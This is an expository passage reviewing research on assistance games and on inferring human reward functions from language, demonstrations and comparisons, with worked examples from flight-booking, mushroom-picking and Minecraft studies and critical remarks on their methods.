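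The evidence so far is a set of calculations on the block example, without human participants. When several goals share a signal, the human's action only narrows the possibilities, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave that case to later work. They argue that a pragmatic robot gives the human more control, whether or not its model of the human is accurate, because the robot responds more strongly to the human's actions. This helps someone who wants goal 1, but someone who wanted goal 2 and happened to start at the side would get the wrong structure.

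### Assistance games at scale

The kitchen and four-block tasks are much smaller than the tasks people want help with. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft where only the human can see the blueprint. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while the earlier studies they compare it with had fewer than 20.

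No computer can store a probability for every possible house, so a neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each location. It also predicts what the human will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible continuations and choose an action, using a search method adapted from AlphaZero, the chess and Go program. A standard reinforcement learning method that didn't separate predicting from acting learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points.

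In tests with a simulated human, the AssistanceZero assistant built about a quarter of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper reduced them only to 241. Sixteen people then built a house with each assistant, with a human expert, and alone. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

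The human model behind these results is essentially literal. It combines imitation of recorded players with a planner that searches for actions that complete the house. The planner assumes that the other player does nothing, so it never picks an action to inform the assistant. The imitation could still have introduced some signalling, because people were building with a human helper in half of the 18 recorded sessions, but there is little sign of this. A model trained only on people building alone predicted people's actions with a helper almost as well as one trained on sessions with a helper (an error of 2.15 against 2.06, where lower is better). However, the recordings come from just five people, so they could easily miss a modest change in behaviour.

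Laidlaw and colleagues say that their assistant shows an understanding of pragmatic communication. In one of their examples, the human corrects a wall that is too tall by breaking a block, and the assistant removes the rest of the extra row. A literal observer can also learn this, since people rarely break blocks they want to keep. The assistant's success is good evidence that assistance games work at this scale, but it did not require a pedagogic model of the human.

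The theoretical paper *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) uses neither kind of human model. It studies a repeated game in which the human's preferences may change from round to round, and prescribes an algorithm for each player. The human's algorithm works out a good joint plan from past preferences and follows the human's half. It rarely changes the plan, which gives the assistant time to learn the other half by trial and error.

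Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The guarantee applies only if the human follows the prescribed algorithm, so it doesn't cover people who don't know the algorithm.

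For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating messages as actions and having a second model play a user with a hidden task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, since its reward would depend on completing the task rather than pleasing the user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses a related method, training assistants by reinforcement learning on conversations with simulated users. This method treats the user as part of the assistant's environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues objected to an earlier model of assistance that did the same, because it leaves out the human's incentive to teach. An assistant trained on simulated users can learn to interpret only the signals that the simulator produces, and according to the study, real users also rephrase things confusingly,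 skip steps and get frustrated.

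## Inferring rewards from what people say

In the kitchen tasks, a person could only hint at wanting soup, by adding tomatoes or waiting. Someone who can talk can ask for soup, and can mention meals that nobody is cooking yet. But people who give an assistant instructions usually want one task done and don't describe their preferences in full. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) studied how much an assistant can learn about a person's reward function from such requests.

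Suppose a traveller looks at three flights and says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and that flight is also the most expensive. An assistant that only notes which flight the traveller wants can't tell whether they like JetBlue, expensive flights or both. But the traveller could have identified the same flight by saying "the expensive flight". Since they said "JetBlue" instead, the airline probably mattered more to them than the price. They may still prefer a cheaper flight when the airline is the same.

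### The flight and the wording

This reasoning treats an utterance as a choice among the things a person could have said, as the rational speech act model does. Lin and colleagues assume that speakers choose their words for two reasons:

P(words | reward) = w × P_action(words | reward, flights) + (1 − w) × P_reward(words | reward)

P_action is high for words that would lead a listener to the speaker's favorite available flight. P_reward is high for words that describe the speaker's preferences, regardless of which flights are available. The weight w, which Lin and colleagues call nearsightedness, measures how much the speaker cares about this booking compared with future ones. The listener applies Bayes' rule to these probabilities to infer the reward function.

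Suppose the traveller either likes JetBlue and ignores price or likes expensive flights and ignores the airline, with equal probability. Both types want the same flight, and "JetBlue" and "expensive" identify it equally well, so P_action is 0.5 for each phrase. Suppose also that people who describe their preferences name the thing they care about 90% of the time. With w at 0.5, the JetBlue fan says "JetBlue" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7, and the other type says it with probability 0.3. After hearing "JetBlue", the listener is 70% sure that the traveller cares about the airline. With w at 1, the listener learns nothing from the wording and stays at 50%.

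To test the model, Lin and colleagues paired online workers as customers and assistants. Each customer received an invented reward function, with eight weights for features such as airline, price and number of stops. The customer described the best of three flights. In each later round, the assistant saw three new flights and could either book one or ask for another description. A correct booking earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100 and asking lost 20. Customers therefore had a reason to give descriptions that would also help in later rounds.

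The 813 games produced 2,568 utterances. Some fit only one set of flights ("i like the flight that is $64"), some list several preferences, and many, such as "one stop that is short", mix the two.

The team then gave the utterances from 91 games to each version of the model and measured how often the reward function it inferred picked the right flight from three new ones. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

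| Evidence the model used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The flight the speaker referred to (w = 1) | 52.8% |
| The wording (w = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both (w = 0.5) | 59.1% |

For comparison, a listener that knew three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the rest would score 60.2%. Using the wording as well as the choice of flight raised accuracy by 6.3 points over using the choice alone, but only 1.3 points over using the wording alone. The wording helped most in early rounds, because people tend to mention their strongest preferences first. Later they repeat themselves, but each new flight they pick still gives some information about every feature.

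Considering what else the person could have said also helped. Lin and colleagues tried two models that inferred a reward function directly from the words, without calculating how likely the person was to choose those words over others. These models scored 53.6% and 52.7%, compared with 57.8% for the wording-only model that included this calculation.

These figures probably overstate what an assistant would learn from ordinary requests, since the 91 test games were the highest-scoring ones, in which the players had communicated best. On the other hand, the network that matched words to flights was right 74% of the time, so the model sometimes misunderstood which flight the speaker meant. Lin and colleagues suggest letting users click on the flight they want as well as describe it, which would remove that source of error.

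### Instructions and descriptions

The traveller's request mixes an order with a preference. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) separate the two in *How to talk so AI will learn*. An instruction specifies which action the listener should take, while a description gives the value of a feature. Which form is better depends on how many choices the listener will make alone afterwards.

In their example, a guide helps a tourist pick mushrooms. Green is worth 2, red 0 and blue −2. Spots add 1, stripes subtract 1 and a solid surface adds nothing, so the best mushroom, a spotted green one, is worth 3. Only the guide knows these values. Each patch has three different mushrooms, and the tourist picks one.

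A literal listener follows an instruction whenever the named mushroom is there and otherwise picks at random. After a description, the listener accepts the stated value, assumes that every other feature is worth 0 on average, and chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 3. The speaker looks for the message that earns this listener the most:

value of a message = (1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in a future patch

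H, the horizon, is the number of patches the tourist will visit, including this one. Like the walker who values the robot's later trips, this speaker cares only about what the listener will do. The speaker in an earlier model, from *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021), has the same goal.

Take a patch with a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a solid blue one (−2). Here is what four true messages are worth:

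| Message | This patch | Future patch | Value if H = 1 | Value if H = 2 | Value if H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.33 | 1.28 | −0.33 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

If the tourist is visiting only this patch, the instruction is best. It is nearly useless in later patches, because two in three will have no spotted red mushroom. If the tourist is visiting four patches, the guide should talk about green mushrooms, even though there are none in this patch. Instructions are more useful when a patch has more mushrooms, because a single feature is then less likely to identify the best one.

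### The pragmatic listener

A pragmatic listener infers which reward functions would have made the message a good one for this speaker to send. An instruction to take the spotted red mushroom is then evidence about the value of spots and redness, so it can guide the listener in patches without that mushroom.

The listener also needs to know H. If it doesn't, it can consider several values at once:

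P(reward | message) ∝ Σ P(message | reward, H) × P(H) × P(reward)

where the sum runs over the possible horizons. The form of the message helps here, because speakers with a short horizon prefer instructions and those with a long one prefer descriptions. A listener who hears "take the spotted red one" will suspect that the guide was thinking only about this patch, and will generalise less.

Sumers and colleagues tested this with 99 people, who each advised 28 tourists visiting one, two or four patches. The participants chose from nine instructions and 16 descriptions and never saw what the tourists did. They mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to the others, as the model predicts. The team then gave all 2,772 messages to different listeners and calculated how much each would earn in a future patch. A listener who picks at random would earn 0 on average,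 and one with perfect knowledge would earn 1.75.

| Listener | Reward per future patch | Regret over 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Hears no message | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The team chose the speaker's β to fit these data, but the last two listeners would have earned at least 0.89 with any whole-number β from 2 to 10.

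The pragmatic listener does better than the literal listener only after instructions. The pragmatic listener that infers H earned 0.42 more per future patch than the literal listener after an instruction, and 0.07 less after a description. The literal listener is a weak baseline for instructions because it treats them purely as orders and learns nothing about other mushrooms. A listener that treated each instruction as an ordinary Boltzmann choice among the three mushrooms would also learn something from it, but the experiment did not include one.

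The small loss on descriptions occurs because people are more honest than the model expects. In the patch above, the false message "spotted is +2" is worth 0.81 to a tourist visiting two patches, more than any of the true messages in the table, because it makes the tourist less likely to pick something else by mistake. A pragmatic listener who hears "spotted is +1" therefore allows that the true value may be different. But participants almost always gave true values, so the listener would have done better to believe them. Sumers and colleagues suggest adding a preference for truth to the speaker model.

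### Combining advice with trial and error

The last column of the table shows regret when the listener can also learn from experience. Regret is the total reward a learner loses by not always picking the best mushroom, so lower is better. The learners used Thompson sampling. Before each choice, the learner draws a reward function at random from its current beliefs and picks the best mushroom according to that function. It then sees a slightly noisy reward and updates its beliefs. While the learner is unsure, its draws vary widely, so it tries different mushrooms until it is nearly certain and keeps picking the same kind.

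To learn from a message, the learner draws at least 100 candidate reward functions from its beliefs, weights each by how well it fits the message under the pragmatic model, and picks one from the weighted set. One message from a person reduced regret by 22% for the pragmatic listener that knew H and by 16% for the literal listener, so much of the benefit came from having advice at all.

Literal obedience also becomes more harmful with time. In 57% of their instructions, people named a mushroom that was not the best one overall. A literal listener told to take solid green mushrooms keeps taking them even after it has learned that spotted green ones are worth more. A pragmatic listener can switch to the spotted ones, because it treats the instruction as evidence about rewards.

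### Misjudging how far ahead the speaker planned

A listener that assumes too short a horizon generalises too little. If the guide tells it to take the spotted red mushroom, it learns mainly that this mushroom is better than the other two in the patch. A listener that assumes too long a horizon generalises too much, because it expects the guide to have chosen advice for many patches. It may conclude that spotted red mushrooms are among the best anywhere, when the guide only meant that the alternatives were worse.

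In the experiment, always assuming a horizon of H = 1 lost more reward than always assuming H = 4, but about two-thirds of the tourists were visiting more than one patch. With people who mostly give orders for the task at hand, assuming a long horizon could do more harm.

In the flight example, such a mistake can grow with each booking. Suppose the traveller says "JetBlue" only to identify the flight, so that w is 1, but the assistant assumes that w is 0. After one booking, the assistant is 90% sure that the airline is what matters to the traveller. After three similar bookings it is 99.9% sure, although the wording contains no evidence about the traveller's preferences. If the assistant instead assumes that w is 1 when the traveller is describing a preference, it stays at 50%. It then ignores useful evidence, but if it knows it is unsure, it can still ask the traveller.

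Inferring the horizon reduces the risk. In the mushroom experiment, the listener that inferred H earned slightly more per future patch than the one that was given it, because participants did not follow the speaker model exactly. But one sentence often gives little evidence about the speaker's horizon. Lin and colleagues found that their model's accuracy would rise from 59.1% to 62.9% if it could always pick the better source of evidence in each round, the wording or the flight. They had no way to make that choice without knowing the right answers, and they point out that it is hard because someone who asks for "the cheap JetBlue flight" may like JetBlue or may just be identifying a flight.

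### Requests in the middle of a task

When people work alongside an assistant, their movements can clarify their words. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a puzzle in which a player wants one of four gems behind locked doors. The player walks towards a door and asks, "Can you pass me the red key?" There are several red keys, and which one is useful depends on which gem the player wants.

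Their system, CLIPS, assumes that the player has planned for both partners. The player follows their own half of the plan and sometimes mentions a few of its coming steps. For each possible gem, CLIPS does the following:

1. It works out a plan for both partners and calculates how likely the player's moves so far would be under that plan.
2. It lists the steps the player might mention, and a language model estimates how likely the actual sentence is as a way of expressing them.
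3. It multiplies the two probabilities by the prior to get a new belief about the gem.

CLIPS then takes the action with the lowest expected cost. For example, if two doors fit a request, it may open the door that leads to two likely gems rather than the door that leads to one. It also doesn't treat its own past actions as evidence of what the player wants. Otherwise, after standing still, it might infer that the player wants a gem that requires no help.

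In 30 of these puzzles, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74. A version that used only the words gave it 0.55, and one that used only the actions gave it 0.31. The 100 people who judged the same situations averaged 0.67. When CLIPS chose how to help, 97% of its choices were correct, compared with 65% for the better of two literal instruction followers. In a simulated household, it could infer from three plates on the table that "the forks and knives" meant three of each.

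CLIPS is pragmatic in a weaker sense than the mushroom listener. Its imagined speaker randomly picks which important steps to mention, without considering how the assistant would interpret different requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed it this way to avoid nested reasoning. Its success is evidence for combining words, actions and planning, but doesn't show whether another level of reasoning would help. CLIPS also evaluates every possible goal, which would be impossible with very many goals.

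### Language models as part of the inference

Newer systems use language models to handle goals that nobody listed in advance. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024), the system prompts a language model to role-play a person with a particular goal and calculates how likely that person would be to say what the user said. "I'd like something sweet" is more likely from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles. This gives the system a model of the speaker without a fixed list of utterances, because a language model assigns a probability to any sentence.

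*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends the assistance game to goals that change during a conversation. For example, a shopper may begin with "buy cake ingredients" and later add "no dairy". The paper's method, GOOD, uses a language model to propose sets of goals in plain language and remove those that no longer fit. In one version, the language model then compares the sets in pairs, and the system favours those that win most often. Ma and colleagues found that this matched users' intentions better than methods with no explicit record of goals. However, the users were simulated, and in the comparisons the language model judges which goals are likelier given the conversation, without modelling why the user chose those words.

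Language models can also combine words with demonstrations. Suppose someone guides a robot arm carrying a mug around a laptop and says only "Stay away." In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest possible path, and asked what the person must have meant. Its suggestions included the right answer 76.4% of the time. A second language model then marked which parts of the scene mattered, and training penalised the reward function for depending on anything else. As in the JetBlue example, the action shows what the person wants done, while the words help identify which features matter.

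The method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than an earlier method that also used language. But the test of unclear instructions covered only six simple preferences, and the researchers created those instructions by removing words. The method also assumes a literal demonstrator.

### How language models compare with explicit models

In all of these systems, a language model does one part of a larger calculation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tried the simpler approach of giving the whole problem to GPT-4V, a 2023 model that can read images. It gave the true gem a probability of 0.29, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four gems. They suggest that the puzzle's spatial reasoning and planning were part of the difficulty, so the result is weak evidence of how well GPT-4V understood the requests.

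*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) used a version of Lin and colleagues' flight task in which the assistant sees the user's choices but no description of what the user wants. After five rounds, a program that did exact Bayesian inference picked the right flight 81% of the time, compared with 58% for the best language model, 51% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 47% for human participants. Most of the language models hardly improved after the first round.

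Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models to imitate the Bayesian program, including its wrong guesses. This raised the models' accuracy from about 37% to between 68% and 76%, while training on the user's true choices raised it to between 53% and 62%. To find out why, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of the trained models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The model trained on the Bayesian program encoded more accurate beliefs about the user's preferences and used them better. The model trained on true choices encoded information about the user that its recommendations did not reflect.

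These studies use a literal observer as the explicit program, so they show that language models can learn Bayesian updating, but not that they can learn to reason about a speaker. Evidence on reasoning about speakers comes from tasks without rewards. Jian and Siddharth compared the phrases that Llama 3 8B, a small model, preferred for identifying furniture with those a rational speech act speaker would choose. The correlation was positive but weak (0.30), and the model tended to favour full literal descriptions over shorter ones that would have been enough.

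In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025), language models matched human interpretations better when they supplied the probabilities for an explicit rational speech act model than when they answered directly. They were more useful for estimating what is likely to be true than what a speaker would say. *PragReST* (2026) instead trains a language model to consider alternative utterances itself, which could make an explicit model unnecessary.

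Most of the language models in these comparisons are small or more than a year old, and current ones may do much better without help. None of the studies compares the reward functions that a language model and an explicit pragmatic listener infer from the same human messages. The flight and mushroom data would both allow this comparison.

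## Comparisons with stated reasons and comparisons built by the teacher

People who compare options for a reward model can convey much less than the traveller or the mushroom guide. They see two options that someone else selected, and they mark one as better. Somebody who prefers one mushroom to another may like its colour, its smell or both, but gives the same label in every case. Researchers have tried to let people convey more by asking for reasons along with the choice and by letting people build the pairs themselves.

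### One label for each feature

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked people which features they preferred as well as which option. They assume that the reward of an option is the sum of the rewards of its features. Someone comparing two mushrooms therefore picks a mushroom, then the better colour, the better size and so on. The method treats each answer as a separate Bradley-Terry comparison, based on the reward for that feature alone. Training then minimises a weighted sum:

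joint loss = (1 − λ) × loss on whole options + λ × loss on features

With λ at 0, this is the standard loss. Peng and colleagues got the best results with λ at 0.5.

Suppose someone picks mushroom A over mushroom B, but prefers B's shape and A's colour. One candidate reward function puts A ahead by 2 on colour and behind by 1 on shape, and another puts A behind by 1 on colour and ahead by 2 on shape. Both put A ahead by 1 overall, so the standard loss is 0.31 for each and the choice alone cannot distinguish them. With λ at 0.5, the joint loss is 0.38 for the first function and 1.88 for the second.

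The method depends on people having preferences about features, but Peng and colleagues note that someone might prefer a football to a basketball without caring about colour, size or bounciness.

### Treating silence as evidence

Peng and colleagues also asked people to describe in words which features mattered. They assumed that any feature a person left out did not affect the choice, and used this assumption to make new training data.

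Suppose mushroom A is (0, 1) and mushroom B is (10, 2), where the first number might measure poison. The person picks A and gives only the poison as the reason. The method swaps the values of the other feature, which gives (0, 2) and (10, 1), and records that the person would still pick the mushroom without poison.

A reward function that subtracts 0.1 for each unit of poison and ignores the other feature puts A ahead by 1 in both the original and swapped pairs, with a loss of 0.31 on each. If training made the function also subtract 1 for each unit of the other feature, A's lead in the original pair would grow to 2 and the loss would fall to 0.13, although the person never mentioned that feature. In the swapped pair, the same change would reduce A's lead to 0 and raise the loss to 0.69. The total loss would rise from 0.63 to 0.82, so adding the swapped pair pushes the weight of the unmentioned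 feature towards zero. A pair with five unmentioned features can produce up to 31 new pairs, one for each combination of swaps.

Peng and colleagues considered filling in every value an unmentioned feature could take, but this would assume the feature never matters to this person, so they chose swaps as the more cautious option. Someone choosing between flights at $300 and $310 may not mention the price, but probably would if one cost $900. Even swaps generalise a little, because the reward model has a single weight for price. Swapping $300 and $310 pulls that weight towards zero, but only weakly because the prices are so close.

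This is a fixed rule, not a model of how people decide what to mention. Such a model would treat silence about a feature as stronger or weaker evidence that it doesn't matter, depending on how often people mention the features that do. Suppose a feature has a 50% chance of mattering, and people mention 90% of the features that matter and 5% of those that don't. If someone doesn't mention the feature, the chance that it matters falls to about 10%. If people mention only half of the features that matter, the chance falls only to 34%.

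People can also leave something unmentioned because it is obvious. If an observer is 95% sure that poison matters, and people mention it only 30% of the time because everyone knows it does, the observer should still be 93% sure after hearing nothing about it, whereas the swap rule would treat poison as irrelevant.

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) uses an earlier version of the rule. In 104 pairs of people, one person steered a robot that collected coloured shapes, and the other could see what the shapes were worth and sent messages after each round. The paper's "pragmatic" learning model gradually reduced the weights of features that the teacher did not mention. It scored close to human learners and better than a literal version. It also included other assumptions about feedback, so the result does not isolate the effect of reducing those weights.

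The messages are a reason for caution because only 34% of the rounds contained a description of features, while 63% contained general praise or criticism, such as "good job". Teachers tended to describe features at first and switch to praise as the learner improved, so in later rounds a teacher might leave out a feature because the learner already understood it.

### What the experiments compare

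Peng and colleagues first tested their method with a simulated person who always answered correctly. The mushrooms had six features, of which one, three or all six affected the reward. The team compared four kinds of query: the choice alone, the choice with feature labels, the choice with a list of relevant features, and all of these together. With the same number of pairs, the full query produced the most accurate reward model and the choice alone the least accurate. The advantage was larger when fewer features mattered.

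Full queries should have an advantage over standard ones simply because they collect more information. With six features, a full query collects one choice, six feature labels and a relevant-or-not mark for each feature, for a total of up to 13 yes-or-no answers, compared with one for the standard query.

It is harder to tell how much interpreting what people leave out adds. The swaps improved on feature labels alone, but they used a list of relevant features that the labels-only learner did not have. A fairer test would give the same list to a learner that used what people mention and ignored what they leave out. When all six features matter, the simulated person lists all six, so there is nothing to swap.

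To test more natural language, the team used people's written descriptions of 20 of the invented reward functions in Lin and colleagues' flight task. GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features. The full method again needed fewer examples than the standard loss to reach the same accuracy.

Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people and assigned 12 to each of three kinds of query: choices alone, choices with feature labels, and choices with both labels and descriptions. Each person answered 30 queries. Reward models trained on their answers followed the same pattern as in the simulations. People who added only feature labels to their choices found it harder to describe their preferences, were more frustrated, and took longer than people who only made choices. People who added both labels and descriptions did not differ significantly from the choice-only group on any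 of these measures.

The team concludes that the richer queries do not significantly increase effort, but the study is too small to rule out a meaningful increase. With 12 people per group, the test would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about two-thirds of the time. The pattern is also odd, because the descriptions were added to the feature labels. If the labels made the task harder, adding a description should not have made it easy again, so the groups may have differed by chance.

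Participants also did not have to explain their own preferences, because the team gave them reward functions in which they could look up which features mattered. People who explain their own choices can be wrong about the cause. As Wu recounts, Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People favoured the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. In Wu's own experiment, the explanations people gave after an unnoticed swap did not differ in length or timing from genuine ones, so a developer could not use either to filter out invented reasons.

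### Reasons in free text

A reason is especially useful when two features always occur together. Suppose that in every comparison a robot handles either a large red box or a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red one because of its size. A reward model can fit these choices perfectly by learning to prefer red, but it will then fail when the large box is blue.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, developed a method for such cases that needs no list of features. A language model turns the stated reason into a list of numbers, which defines a direction in a mathematical space. Another network represents each trajectory as a point in the same space. The method splits the reward of a trajectory in two:

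reward = reward along the direction of the reason + reward from everything else

During training, the part of the reward along the stated reason must explain the choice by itself under the Bradley-Terry formula. The method also penalises any difference between the two trajectories in the rest of the reward.

For example, suppose the large red box gets 3 points along the direction of "because it is larger" and 4 from everything else, while the small blue box gets 1 and 1. Under the standard loss, the red box is ahead by 5, so training has little left to correct. The new method counts only the lead of 2 along the stated reason, and adds a penalty based on the square of the difference from everything else, 3² = 9. Training shrinks that difference, which removes most of the influence of colour. A softer version, suited to choices that depend on several features, only favours rewards in which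 the stated reason accounts for more of the lead than everything else does.

The team trained reward models on two tasks, one where the larger cube was always red and one where it was always blue, then swapped the colours. When the task was to pick up the larger cube, standard training on both tasks identified the better trajectory 60% of the time. An extension of Peng and colleagues' method scored 62%, the strict version of the new method 82% and the softer version 63%. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, the strict version still scored 78%.

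However, every reason in these tests came from a program that knew how the reward worked. For the cubes, the program always correctly gave size as the reason. A person who chose by colour but talked about size would lead the method to suppress the feature that had affected the choice.

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used reasons that people gave. Their data consist of 350 comparisons of a simulated vehicle's paths, tagged with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The reward model learned to predict the tags as well as the choices. The team also tried a smoothing penalty that doesn't use the reasons and discourages large rewards and sudden changes from one step to the next.

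The vehicle then trained on a mixture of the ordinary task reward and the learned reward, with the learned reward at a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. Three judges compared the resulting paths without knowing which method had produced them:

| How the reward model was trained | Reached goal safely (0.1 / 0.2) | Preferred by judges (0.1 / 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 67% / 65% | 33% / 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 73% / 68% | 65% / 67% |
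| Choices and smoothing | 75% / 82% | 68% / 82% |
| Choices, reasons and smoothing | 78% / 73% | 67% / 80% |

Adding reasons to choices helped a great deal, but smoothing without reasons helped at least as much. With smoothing, adding reasons made no clear difference to the judges. The reasons may therefore have helped mainly by stabilizing a reward model trained on little data. Comparing only the first two rows would not have revealed this possibility.

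### Telling people what to look at

Demonstrations raise a problem much like the problem of silence. Someone who carries a mug past a laptop at varying distances may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on keeping the mug upright. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, extend the Boltzmann rule to show why the robot can't tell which:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ)

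Here φᵢ is the amount of feature i in the path, θᵢ is how much the person values it, and βᵢ is how much they attended to it. Only the product βᵢ × θᵢ affects behaviour, so a person who doesn't value a feature and a person who doesn't attend to it behave identically. The robot therefore looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations, tells the person which ones it is unsure about, and requests new demonstrations that take them into account.

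*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026), a follow-up, replaced the new demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person demonstrated well and discards what it learned about the neglected ones. It also assumes that features a language model rates as irrelevant have little weight. With this revised prior, it tends to ask about pairs that differ in the neglected features. It can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it.

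Such an explanation changes what the answer means. Suppose path A scores 2 points higher than path B for its distance from a laptop, but 1 point lower for its distance from a person. Someone with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time when the robot simply asks which path is better, but picks B 73% of the time when it asks them to focus on distance from the person. The robot's formula therefore counts only the feature the robot named. If someone ignores the request and picks A for the sake of the laptop, the robot takes this as evidence that passing close to people is good.

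In simulations of two tasks, the revised prior earned 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five queries and 11.3% more after ten, averaged over 20 configurations. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries in a case where the simulated person had neglected two features. These gains all came from the prior alone, without explanations. Adding explanations to the standard method eventually made it do worse. Answers about one feature don't show how to balance it against the others, and they don't correct mistaken beliefs about irrelevant features.

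The results were better with people. In a study with 12 participants, the prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward after ten queries, and helped more together. Explanations also made the queries easier to answer. But the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study did not test whether the robot could find them itself. Participants did not significantly prefer the explanations, and one said they liked balancing the features themselves.

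### Why a teacher can beat one bit

So far, people could only add information to pairs they did not select. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, released in August 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference, Mirenzi and Admoni (2027) let the person build the pair. They call the chooser a teacher and the observer a learner. For example, the teacher makes two arrangements of objects and marks one as better.

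To see why this could help, count information in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely candidates. Suppose 16 reward functions are equally likely and answers are never wrong. If the learner asks about a pair on which the candidates split 8 to 8, either answer gives 1 bit. If they split 4 to 12, there is a one in four chance that the answer leaves 4 candidates, which gives 2 bits, and a three in four chance that it leaves 12, which gives only 0.42. The average is 0.81 bits. In general, a pair that splits the candidates into shares of m and 1 − m gives an average of

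−m × log₂(m) − (1 − m) × log₂(1 − m)

bits. This is never more than 1, and equals 1 only when m is ½. The limit applies to every learner that selects pairs without knowing the answer.

If the true reward function is among the 4, a teacher who knows it can choose that pair on purpose and give 2 bits. The advantage can be much larger. Suppose a robot has to learn how close to the edge of a table it may put a mug, and there are 1,024 possible limits. A learner that halves the possibilities with each question needs 10 questions, while a teacher needs only two examples: the acceptable position closest to the edge and the next one out, which is unacceptable.

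The learner here is still a literal observer. It discards the reward functions that a pair contradicts but infers nothing from the teacher's choice of that pair over another. The advantage comes entirely from the teacher's choices, as in Ho and colleagues' tile experiment, where an ordinary algorithm learned more from people who were teaching.

A comparison still gives only one constraint on the reward function, whereas one demonstration implies that the chosen path is at least as good as many others. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, found that demonstrations left the smallest range of possible reward functions after five queries of each kind. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did, because they can rank any two paths, including two that nobody would choose to demonstrate. This fits Jeon and colleagues' results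 on which kind of feedback to request first.

Mirenzi and Admoni simulated learners with between 10 and 30 reward weights to find. They counted the rounds needed to reach an average alignment of 0.8 with the true weights, where 1 is a perfect match. The number of rounds grew in proportion to the number of weights:

| Who builds the pairs | Rounds per weight | Rounds for 20 weights |
|---|---|---|
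| The learner | 1.6 | 32 |
| Teachers who always know what the learner believes | 0.8 | 16 |
| Teachers with an outdated view of the learner | 1.1 | 22 |
| Teachers whose view the learner helps to correct | 0.95 | 19 |

### When the teacher's view is out of date

To pick a good pair, the teacher has to know what the learner still needs to learn. In Mirenzi and Admoni's example, family members teach a robot to set the table. On Monday, one teaches it where the cutlery goes, and on Thursday, another teaches it where the mug goes. When the first person returns, not knowing this, they waste time teaching it about the mug. In the simulations with outdated views, four teachers took turns of two rounds each, and each knew only about their own pairs.

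Mirenzi and Admoni call this mismatch teacher-model drift. In the example with 16 equally likely reward functions, it is

drift = log₂(candidates the teacher thinks are left / candidates actually left)

Suppose a second teacher reduces the 16 candidates to 4 while the first is away. The first teacher still thinks there are 16, so the drift is log₂(16/4) = 2 bits. If the first teacher now shows a pair that rules out the same 12 candidates, they expect it to give 2 bits, but it gives none. In general, a pair gives at least the number of bits the teacher expects minus the drift. It gives more than this minimum if it keeps some candidates the learner has already discarded. For example, a pair that rules out half of the 12 discarded candidates and half of the remaining 4 gives 1 bit, as the teacher expects.

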